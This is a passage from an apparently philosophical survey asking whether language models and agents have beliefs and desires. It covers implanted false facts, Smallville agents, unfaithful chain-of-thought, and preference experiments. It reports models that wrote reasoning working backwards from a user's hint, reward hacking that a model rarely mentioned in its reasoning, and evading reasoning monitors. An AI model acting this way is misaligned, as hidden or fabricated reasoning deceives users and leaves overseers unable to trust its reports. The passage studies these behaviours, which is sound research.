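In most of these tests the model only had to give an answer, but some came closer to action. In the smart oven task it had to write a working program, and in another it had to repair a trading algorithm using simulated tools. In the trading task, the model trained on the Fibonacci documents proposed a strategy based on the invented research and wrote code for it. An instruction to improve the program's predictions, together with a belief about what traders do, led it to choose that strategy. This resembles the practical generalization, although the user supplied the goal.

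Other experiments have changed models' conduct more broadly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about whether Claude tends to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behaviour, but training on them could make it more or less common. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow. Two models then given identical further training could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents had described. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour in tests where models acted as agents.

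These experiments show that implanted content can affect a model's behavior, but perhaps not in the way folk psychology describes. Someone who reads that she tends to cheat at cards doesn't usually start cheating as a result. She might if she also wanted to live up to her reputation, or had concluded that resisting was pointless. To count the results as practical reasoning, researchers would have to find a similar desire or further belief in the model. Otherwise the documents may simply have taught it what kind of character to be.

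### Changing one belief and leaving the others

The document method also does better than ROME on functional discreteness, with some qualifications. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. They found that a very small addition to the weights, of the same simple form as ROME's *abᵀ*, could hold an implanted fact if they repeated the training ten times. Removing the addition would restore the original model and so remove the belief. Network A, by contrast, had no group of weights whose removal would delete only "Dogs have fur".

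The comparison is slightly unfair to Network A, because the researchers put the new fact in a removable addition, while the model's own knowledge is not separated from the rest of the network in this way. The addition could also make a model bring up the new topic where it wasn't relevant. One model that had learned a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when a user asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing in the ordinary web pages and starting each invented document with a special tag, but they did not eliminate it.

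*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to measure how a model's other beliefs change when it is trained on a false fact. For example, a model that learns that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 should become more confident that textbooks will change in 2026, but its unrelated beliefs should stay the same. A 3-billion-parameter model consistently made the expected changes, but its unrelated beliefs shifted too. An 8-billion-parameter model kept its unrelated beliefs mostly stable, but did not always make the expected changes. Neither model met both requirements of the folk picture. The measurements also depend on a disputed kind of probe, one that looks for a direction of truth.

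### Belief or supposition

A critic can say that a model with an implanted fact only supposes that the fact is true. Actors and novelists often reason from suppositions, and a good one draws the same conclusions as a believer would. Cohen and colleagues got their best results on the Prince questions by putting "Imagine that" and the new fact at the start of the prompt, without changing the weights. This outperformed ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA. So drawing the consequences of a new fact, which weight-edited models failed to do, doesn't by itself show that a model believes the fact, since it may only be supposing it.

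Probes don't settle the matter. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. It classified most of them as true in both the document-trained model and the prompted model, even though the prompted model dropped them as soon as someone challenged it. The probe seems to have followed whatever the model was currently treating as true, like some of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested.

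The researchers then trained a stricter probe on true and false implanted facts to find a difference that carried over to a new fact. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all of the false events dated after the model's training data and three of the five dated before, but only when documents had implanted them. Detecting a falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe partly relied on how surprising the invented documents sounded. But the probe also responded to features that are active for hypothetical situations, which gives the critic some support.

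Behavioural tests give a clearer answer. Slocum and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true. It answered direct questions as the document-trained model did, but stopped doing so when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. They then trained a model to pretend, using conversations in which a prompt told it that certain claims were false and that it must act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model showed no sign of believing the claims. Training on documents therefore has a different effect from training to pretend, even when the documents carry a warning that they are false.

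The most useful test gave the models a reason to stop pretending, by describing situations in which an answer based on the false fact would cause real harm. The model told to pretend often abandoned the fact. For subtle falsehoods and past events, the document-trained model held to it far more often. A guest who is only playing along with a host's claim that some mushrooms are edible will speak up when a child reaches for one. Folk psychology distinguishes belief from supposition by whether the thought still guides what someone does when the result matters to her.

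The document-trained model might have repeated what it had learned without considering the danger. This is less likely because the pretending model, which has the same underlying model, did respond to danger. A better test would also change the model's goal and check whether the same belief then led to a different choice.

Attempts to get the same result from a prompt have partly succeeded. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents about many facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, so that researchers could later supply a new fact the same way. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still dropped the belief when someone argued against it over several turns.

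Some implanted facts look like suppositions. The model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. A physics student might do the same with an exercise set in an imaginary universe. But when the model that learned the false result in Kansas was asked to find the error in a passage reporting the amendment's success, it quibbled about details of the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

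## Agents whose beliefs and goals are written in English

*Language agents* are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store observations, goals and plans as English sentences between calls. They keep what look like their beliefs and goals in a text file that anyone can open, whereas researchers who implant a fact in a model's weights can judge whether the model believes it only from what the model later writes and does. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 language agents, the simulated residents of a small town called Smallville. They used GPT-3.5, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time.

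### How a resident of Smallville works

Each resident starts as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. The program splits the paragraph into statements, which become the first entries in John's "memory stream", a dated list in plain English. As he moves around the town, the program adds what he does and sees to the list.

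The list soon grows too long for the model to read at once, so the program scores every memory and passes on only the highest-scoring ones:

*score = recency + importance + relevance*

The program scores each memory by adding its recency, importance and relevance, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, which leaves 89% after a day and 43% after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each new memory, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation.

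Bogdan objected that novelty and importance decide which thoughts affect a person, and that folk psychology's generalizations leave both out. Park and colleagues had to build a similar way of selecting memories into their agents. A memory with a low score has no effect on an agent, whatever its content.

The program makes a resident "reflect" when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day. The model reads the latest 100 memories and proposes three questions that they could answer. The program retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, citing its evidence by number. For example, it concluded from entries about a student's reading and writing that the student, Klaus Mueller, is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program adds these conclusions to the memory stream, where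 they can support further ones. Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with. Without reflections, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. With reflections, he chose Maria, who was also absorbed in research.

The model also generates a plan for each day in five to eight steps, then divides these into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, when the model generates only what Klaus should do at the moment, he eats lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1 p.m.

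### From a wish to a walk in the garden

John's son Eddy studies music. His description includes the statement that he wants to spend more hours a day on a composition. Given this and a summary of the previous day, the model writes a plan for Eddy to compose from one to five in the afternoon. When it fills in the details, it adds a short walk at 4:05. The program prompts the model for a location, the model selects the garden, and ordinary game software moves Eddy's figure there.

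John has come home early. The program records that he saw Eddy walking and retrieves other memories about Eddy. The model then generates a suggestion that John react by asking about the composition. It rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates his question. Eddy replies that the piece is going well and that walking helps clear his head.

The stored sentences play these roles:

| Stored sentence, in paraphrase | Role |
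|---|---|
| Eddy wants to spend more hours a day composing | Eddy's desire |
| Eddy is working on a composition for his class | Eddy's belief |
| Compose from one to five | Eddy's intention |
| Eddy is taking a short walk | John's belief, from observation |
| Eddy walks in the garden when he thinks about music | John's belief, from memory |

Some of the pattern is missing from the file. The file doesn't include the belief that links Eddy's desire to his action, which is that composing from one to five would give him the extra hours he wants, so the model supplied it. John's desire is harder to find. The nearest candidates are the statements that he loves his family and loves to help people, and the model inferred that a man like that would ask his son about his music.

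Park and colleagues gave Isabella Rodriguez a more explicit goal, to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from five to seven. She invited friends and customers as she met them, and spent the afternoon before the party decorating the cafe. Her friend Maria, whose description mentioned a crush on Klaus, helped her decorate and then invited him to the party. By the end, twelve residents had heard about the party, and the researchers found the conversation in which each of them learned of it.

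Five of the twelve residents invited to Isabella's party came. When Park and colleagues interviewed the other seven, three said they had conflicts. Rajiv, a painter, was busy with his next show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Folk psychology predicts that someone who wants to go to a party, and knows when and where it is, will go, other things being equal. Rajiv's absence is an ordinary exception because he was busy, but nobody has explained why the other four stayed away. They may have forgotten, or they may have said they were interested only to be polite. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training as an assistant made the residents too agreeable. Isabella, for example, rarely turned down suggestions for the party, even ones that didn't match her interests, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she later said that she was very interested in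 literature.

The residents also made odd mistakes in inference. Tom wasn't sure that there was a party but remembered what he had to discuss with Isabella at it, because the program had retrieved one memory without the other. Forgetful people make similar mistakes, though few would remember what they had to discuss at a party while unsure that there was one.

Park and colleagues had 100 people rank interview answers by how believable they were. Answers from the complete system ranked above those from versions without reflection or planning and those that paid workers wrote in character. The study was not intended to test folk psychology, and a character in a novel can also be believable. Park and colleagues compare the residents to animated Disney characters and say that the residents' behaviour does not imply genuine agency.

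### English as the language of thought

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find it hard to resist the conclusion that the residents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. On their account, believing that P is having a sentence in the memory stream that means P, and desiring P is having one that says the agent desires P. They argue that the agents meet Fodor's conditions because English sentences can be true or false, their presence in memory helps cause what the agent does, and an observer can reason about the agent's behaviour from its beliefs and desires. Fodor argued that thinking needs an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that English is that language for these agents.

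The case for the first two conditions is good. However, a sentence's meaning in English doesn't settle its meaning for the agent. A programmer could make the agent store the opposite of every goal and reverse it on reading. Isabella would then hold a party because her file listed the goal of avoiding one. We could still work out what the sentences meant from how the program used them.

Park and colleagues' interviews support the claim about causes. A resident called Abigail denied knowing Rajiv when she had no access to her observations, but described him when she did. Maria had no idea what to give Wolfgang for his birthday without her reflections; with them, she suggested books on composing music. The researchers removed whole classes of memory and tested answers, not actions. But a programmer could just as easily delete a single sentence and leave the rest alone, which Ramsey and colleagues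 thought impossible for Network A.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support the third condition only with the sentence about an observer's reasoning. That sentence shows that ascribing beliefs to the agents is useful, but Fodor asked for more than usefulness. Their paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* gives a better reason, which is that the program specifies how the model uses the stored sentences when it decides what to do, so some of them play the role of beliefs and others the role of desires. That paper is about safety, and according to a footnote, its arguments would work even if the agents only behaved as though they had mental states.

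However, the memory stream does not separate beliefs from desires as clearly as this suggests. In Fodor's picture, the same symbol can sit in the belief box or the desire box, but the memory stream is a single box. "Eddy wants to spend more hours composing" is in the same list as "Eddy is a student", and read literally it records a *belief about* what Eddy wants. A person can believe that she wants to learn Greek and never open a grammar book. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that Fodor's boxes stood for causal roles, and that a sentence about wanting is a desire if it moves the agent as a desire would, as Isabella's did. But then the sentence is a desire because of how the language model responds to the word "wants", which the file doesn't show.

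### Puppets, tables and notebooks

Fodor's conditions do not restrict where a state gets its causal powers, so the residents could meet them even if they fit folk psychology only because programmers made them fit. The program shows the model a character's goals and memories and asks what the character would do, and these instructions come close to stating the practical generalization. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also have a test that excludes puppets. A marionette may move just as a believer would, but the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. The residents differ from marionettes because Park and colleagues chose Isabella's goal and Maria's crush, but none of them decided that Maria would invite Klaus.

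The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives more weight to where goals come from. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, summarizes his 2024 argument. Butlin accepts that the residents are agents but doubts that they have desires. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he sees no value in it. The man's state combines with his beliefs to make him act, but it is unconnected to anything else he cares about. According to Butlin, creatures acquire and revise desires in ways that tend to make those desires cohere, for example when frustration leads them to give one up. The residents reflect on their memories, but their goals stay as the designers wrote them. Isabella's new interest in literature is a partial exception, though she seems to have picked it up by agreeing with people. Butlin's requirement goes beyond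 Fodor's list, so an agent could fail it and still meet the third condition.

The puppet test also creates a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. John's next action depends on GPT-3.5's answer to a question about John. If the model has beliefs about what John would do, it looks like a puppeteer. If it has no beliefs, something without beliefs is doing all of John's reasoning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex, which would make it part of John. That would be an odd sort of part, since the same model also plays the other 24 residents. But the model handles each request separately, so the residents may share a program without sharing a part, as two calculators can.

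Even if the model is part of John, Fodor's third condition has to be tested again inside it. The mechanism in Fodor's example only had to match shapes to add "Mary swam" to the belief box, but GPT-3.5 has to read a paragraph about a man and his son and produce a sensible action for the man. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that reasoning inside language models already follows familiar patterns, but the evidence from networks and traced computations is mixed. The design of language agents does help in one way, because it puts retrieved memories into the prompt. Models that could not combine the separately learned facts about Russ and Hay could do so when both facts were in the prompt.

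Ned Block's thought experiment involves an enormous table that lists a reply to every possible prompt. If such a table replaced GPT-3.5 and gave the same replies, Isabella's sentence would still lead to invitations and a party. Few people would say that the table reasons. Anyone who concludes that the residents would then have no beliefs must accept that sentences in a file, and the behaviour that follows from them, are not enough for belief. Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, likewise argues that the behaviour and architecture of language agents cast doubt on whether they have the relevant mental states.

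Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, so finding beliefs in a text file may be less absurd than it seems. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in his notebook and sets off, as someone else would after remembering it. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because he always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts it automatically.

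The memory stream fits this description fairly well. The program consults it before almost everything a resident does, though it sometimes fails to find the right entry. But Otto had a mind before he had a notebook, whereas without the memory stream, all that is left of John Lin is a language model with no information about him. So the comparison supports counting the memory stream as part of an agent's mind only if the language model already has enough of a mind to extend.

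The file also leaves out some of what an agent believes. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century author of the same name. The mistake came from what GPT-3.5 had learned in training, so nobody could have found it by reading her memories.

### Does the writing do the reasoning?

In Smallville, a written plan leads to action because the game is designed to carry it out. It is less clear whether a model's written reasons lead to its decision. Written reasoning *causes* an answer if the answer depends on it, so that changing a step would change the conclusion to match. It *rationalizes* an answer if something else has already settled the answer and the model writes steps that lead to it.

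Lindsey and colleagues found that the reasoning Claude 3.5 Haiku writes sometimes matches its internal computation and sometimes does not. Asked to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down, the model took the square root and then multiplied, as it wrote that it did. They then replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not compute, and told it that a user had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4. A trace of its computation showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. This is worse than the model's false account of how it adds, which it gave after doing the sum, because here the false account is the reasoning that is supposed to produce the answer.

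In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

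In a further experiment, a model learned during training to cheat on tasks where the scoring system rewarded a wrong answer. It cheated on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six sets of tasks, it mentioned the trick in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

A model that omits a hint from its written reasoning is not necessarily rationalizing. The reasoning may have contributed to the answer along with the hint, just as Clouseau may have relied on both the train and the hotel. Folk psychology also allows for agents who don't know all their reasons, since people often don't. The omissions are stronger evidence against the idea that English is the agent's language of thought. When an unmentioned hint determines the answer, the state that caused the answer was in the activations, and someone reading the English would not find it.

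The rate of rationalization depends heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without hints, using pairs of questions such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on only 0.04% when it could reason at length. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the same model had failed to mention most of the hints it used. Hints may be particularly easy to omit, because a model can use one without working anything out.

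Emmons and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. If a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning it writes may have no effect on its answer. If it needs to write to do the task, the steps it relies on tend to appear in the text. This fits the experiments on Russ and Hay and on Filbry and colleagues' proteins, where models did much better when they could write out the steps. A full test would also change one of the written steps and check that the conclusion changed with it. Cooney found that models trained to hide a belief in their answers can still reveal it in their written reasoning.

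### Agents since Smallville

In 2023, designers were already building agents that did more than talk and walk around. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft. Whenever it made a new item, it saved the instructions and could reuse them as a single step in making something harder. In *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, Mitchell (2025) interviews Robert Yang, whose team combines language models with separate modules that control behaviour. Current agents commonly write code, search the web and run programs, and many keep plans and notes that they revise as they work. Their developers also train the models to reason at length before acting, which GPT-3.5 did not do.

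In some respects, coding agents strengthen the case that Fodor's conditions are met. A coding agent usually receives instructions addressed to it, whereas GPT-3.5 received questions about John, so there is less reason to think of the model as a puppeteer. The agent also gets results from outside, so when a test it is trying to pass fails, it can read the error, change its view of what is wrong and try another repair. Looking for a new way round an obstacle is a mark of desire, and the rhyming experiments did not test for it.

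In other respects, newer models weaken the argument. It relied on the agent's thoughts being in English, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, as they did with Gurnee and colleagues' two-step questions. A plan in a memory file may therefore leave out inferences that earlier models would have had to spell out. Training can also give a model preferences that aren't recorded in any file. Isabella's designers could have deleted the sentence that gave her the wish for a party, but they could not have removed her readiness to agree with everyone by editing her memories.

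## Whether a model's choices follow from its beliefs and preferences

If training has given a model preferences that aren't recorded in any file, the obvious way to find them is to watch what the model chooses. Studying its world model won't reveal them, since a network can track a game perfectly without preferring that either side win. The practical generalization is about choice: people try to do what they believe will get them what they want. But it leaves out how sure they are and how much they want it. Decision theory accounts for both, and Fodor expected any psychology of action to respect it.

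### A rule for choice

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it is a nuisance that costs her 2, in whatever units measure what she cares about, and getting wet would cost her 5. To apply the rule, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each act, and takes the act with the highest total:

*value of an act = P(rain) × value if it rains + P(dry) × value if it stays dry*

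Carrying the umbrella is worth −2 whatever the weather. If the probability of rain is *p*, leaving it at home is worth −5*p*. She should therefore carry it when 5*p* is greater than 2, that is, when *p* exceeds 0.4. If getting wet is worth only −1 to her, she should never carry it, even when rain is certain, because carrying it is worse than getting wet. If getting wet is worth −10, she should carry it whenever *p* exceeds 0.2.

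| Chance of rain | Getting wet costs 1 | Getting wet costs 5 | Getting wet costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | leave it | leave it | carry it |
| 0.6 | leave it | carry it | carry it |

To test whether a system follows the rule, researchers can change its belief alone, then its desire alone, and check that its choice changes only where the two together require it. Raising the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.6 should change the choice only in the middle column. Raising the penalty for getting wet from 5 to 10 should change it in the first row but not the second. A system that had only learned to associate rain with umbrellas would carry one in every column of the second row, even for someone who doesn't mind getting wet.

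Conversation allows a similar test. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people ask questions because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. So a visitor who asks the way to the station should stop asking once she finds a map, and shouldn't ask someone she thinks is another tourist.

A single choice reveals very little about a person's beliefs and preferences. Someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain may hate getting wet, or she may distrust the forecast and put the chance at 60%. If getting wet is 10 units bad for her in the first case and 5 in the second, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 3 in both (0.3 × 10 or 0.6 × 5). To tell the two explanations apart, one has to see what she does when the forecast or the stakes change.

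Researchers also have to find out what a model believes. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that the usual measures of a model's confidence are all unreliable. The confidence a model states depends partly on random sampling, the consistency of its repeated answers depends on settings the user controls, and the probability of a next word is not the probability of a fact. Decision theorists instead infer beliefs from choices. If getting wet is as bad for someone as losing $5, and she would pay $2 but not $3 to stay dry, she must think the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6. But this inference assumes that she weighs outcomes by their probability, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

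Folk psychology doesn't require a person's choice to change exactly at the threshold. If someone takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is 35%, nobody needs to explain why, but it would be much stranger if she became less likely to take it as the chance of rain rose.

Another objection is that a program whose only output is text does not act at all. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires. Both points seem right, and the objection is even weaker for an agent that edits files and runs programs.

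### Preferences among 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of models' preferences that uses this framework. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

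They then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average value *μ(x)* and a variance *σ²(x)*, which allows for some inconsistency, and

*P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )*

where *Φ* turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the average values are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, for example, a model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The values fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

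Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers, for example, a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. No set of fixed values can produce such a cycle. If a model chose between each pair at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did.

Two further experiments test more directly how preferences combine with beliefs. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues compared the value a model gave to a gamble with the average value it gave to the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. These values were closer in larger models, including when the prompt didn't state the probabilities. For example, the value a model gave to a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the values it gave to individual candidates winning, weighted by their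 chances. The model had to estimate those chances from its own information about politics.

The second experiment tested whether models value some things as means to others. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. Suppose one starting point leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one nothing, the starting points should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' valuations fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This is some evidence that the models value things by what they are likely to lead to, as the practical generalization requires.

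When the models answered freely, their choices followed their values less closely. One question asked which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. On such questions, even the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted value only a little over 60% of the time, though that is far better than chance when there are many paintings to choose from.

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference, and a consistent ranking might not come from its own desires. A good journalist could rank 500 outcomes by how welcome most readers would find them, and her ranking would contain few cycles, but it would not describe what she wants. More data would not remove this weakness. The choices were also hypothetical, so the models' answers did not affect what anyone received.

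Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference when asked directly. They conclude that the choices reveal values that direct questions miss. People's choices can also reveal prejudices they sincerely deny. But we usually infer those prejudices from what people do when something is at stake, whereas GPT-4o's choices and denials here are both answers to questions.

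GPT-4o also discounts future money as people tend to. When it chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, the value it placed on the later sum fell quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. An ideally consistent planner would discount at a constant rate. Since the third condition concerns how believers actually behave, this departure from the ideal makes the model fit folk psychology better.

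### What models say they like and which room they enter

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared models' statements with their behaviour. They first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Consciousness came up 80 times in Claude Sonnet 4's 100 answers to one version of the question, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 favoured AI and creativity. In separate sessions, each model then explored a simulated building with four rooms of 20 letters each. The letters in one room concerned the model's favourite topics, and the letters in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Every session began with a tour that showed the model what each room held, and the rooms changed places between sessions.

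When the models could move freely, Claude Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters about its favourite topics and about two of each of the other kinds. Sonnet 4 read 9.8 about its favourites and between two and three of each of the other kinds. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference. Its stated favourites made up 26% of what it read, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

The researchers then introduced coins. In one condition, entering the room of favourite topics cost 20 coins, the room of criticism cost 2, and the other two rooms cost 10 each. In another, entering the room of favourite topics earned the model 2 coins, the room of criticism 20, and the other two rooms 10 each. Each model had ten sessions in each condition, and the table gives the average number of letters it read.

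| Model | Paying to enter: favourites | Paying to enter: criticism | Earning by entering: favourites | Earning by entering: criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

Opus 4's choices fit its preferences best. It kept reading letters about its favourite topics when they cost ten times as much as criticism, and still slightly preferred them when criticism paid ten times as much. Oddly, it read more of these letters when it had to pay for them than when they were free, but it read more of everything in the paid sessions, and their share of its reading fell from about 43% to 36%.

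Tagliabue and Dung never told the models what coins were for, which makes the results hard to compare with the rule for choice. Without knowing what a coin is worth to a model, nobody can calculate which room it should enter. Sonnet 4 also failed to understand that one payment let it read as many letters as it liked, and Opus 4 sometimes behaved as though it had run out of money when it had plenty. A false belief about prices is an ordinary explanation of a bad purchase, but it also means the experiment changed the models' beliefs in ways the researchers did not intend.

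Some of the behaviour fits the practical generalization less easily. Sonnet 4 would say it was going to visit another room and then keep reading in the same one. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly walked in and out of the room that gave the most coins, collecting an average of 1,150 in ten minutes, though it had no use for them. People also collect useless things, but they don't usually lose interest in everything else as soon as they are offered some.

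Tagliabue and Dung define a preference by the agreement between what a model says and what it does, and they accept that a more demanding definition might require particular inner states. The experiment does show that, for two of these models, answers in one conversation help predict choices in another. To test the rule more fully, researchers could tell a model that someone had swapped the letters in two of the rooms. If the model likes philosophy and not just Room 2, it should change rooms.

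### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied a task with an explicit goal. A model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can from several buttons, each with a different average reward. In one example, the model has tried four of five buttons, and the red one has given the best rewards. A greedy player would press red again. But with 45 presses left, it is usually worth trying the yellow button once, because at worst this wastes one press and it could improve all the rest. On the last press, trying yellow just to learn about it would be pointless. The right choice depends on what the player believes and wants, and on how many presses remain to use what it learns.

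Schmied and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2, a model family Google released in 2024. The models' written reasoning about what to do was correct 87% of the time. Yet even when it was correct, they took the greedy action 64% of the time. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried about 65% of them in the whole game, and without written reasoning all three sizes tried only a quarter.

Folk psychology can explain why people fail to do what they know they should. A man who believes he ought to save money may spend it because he has a stronger desire for something in a shop window. Greedy play would have a similar explanation if the models cared more about the next reward than about the total. However, the smallest model also tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the record, even if that button gave poor rewards. In one analysis it did this 96% of the time, compared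 with 14% for the largest model. No plausible desire explains this tendency. It looks like a habit of continuing patterns, which the first stage of training teaches.

Alternatively, the written reasoning may not have expressed the belief that guided the choice. On either explanation, the step from belief to action failed too often for a hedge such as "other things being equal" to account for easily.

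However, the gap depends on training. When Schmied and colleagues trained the models further by rewarding them for the results of their choices, the gap narrowed and the models explored more, though still too little. Developers now train agents in similar ways on a far larger scale, so the 64% figure is weak evidence about current systems. The finding still shows that a model can have the right knowledge and write it down without being disposed to act on it.

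Other researchers have changed a model's beliefs and checked whether its behavior changed. Models told different things about their training have behaved differently, in line with their preferences. In the experiments with implanted facts, a false belief about baking temperatures changed the code that a model wrote for an oven. These results cover the first half of the test. The second half would be to keep the belief about temperatures and change the aim, say from baking a cake to keeping the kitchen cool.

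### The same choice in other words

Rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change a model's beliefs or preferences, so it should not change the model's choice. In practice it often does, which is why Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a serious threat.

In their second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a well-being questionnaire adapted from one that psychologists use on people. The models rated their agreement with 42 statements about topics such as independence and purpose in life, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated the questionnaire with small additions to the instructions, such as a request to put a flower emoji after every word. These additions generally changed the ratings, though not simply at random. If a person's ratings changed after such an irrelevant request, we would doubt that the questionnaire measured anything lasting.

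Murray Shanahan and colleagues offered an explanation of such instability in a 2023 paper that described chatbots as playing roles. An actor playing Macbeth says that he wants the crown, but the want belongs to the character. Behind a chatbot's character there may be no actor with wants of his own, and even the character may be unsettled. They illustrated this with a guessing game in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks questions about it. A person picks an object at the start, but a chatbot may not, and if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, a model that says it loves philosophy may be continuing one of several characters that the conversation so far allows.

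Raphaël Millière has argued that the training which makes chatbots helpful and harmless produces only shallow dispositions, tendencies that particular prompts can trigger or bypass. On this view, the training doesn't give a model the ability to weigh its aims against one another. Someone who wanted to keep dangerous instructions out of the wrong hands would refuse to give them in a short story as well as in reply to a direct request. If a model refuses the direct request but writes a story containing the instructions, its behaviour suggests that it has separate tendencies to refuse and to comply, and doesn't weigh one against the other.

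People are sensitive to wording too. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outbreak that would kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 of them, 72% of people preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when the same programme was described as resulting in 400 deaths. Nobody concluded that these people had no desires. But folk psychology can explain this effect, because the two descriptions draw attention to different things people care about, lives saved and lives lost. A flower emoji's effect is harder to explain this way, because it is less clear what the emoji draws attention to.

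Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies on behalf of models. The first is that each conversation contains its own agent. A model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday would then be two agents, the second of which wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. This fits the finding that models answer related questions about the future more consistently within one conversation than across several. It also means that researchers can test stability within a conversation.

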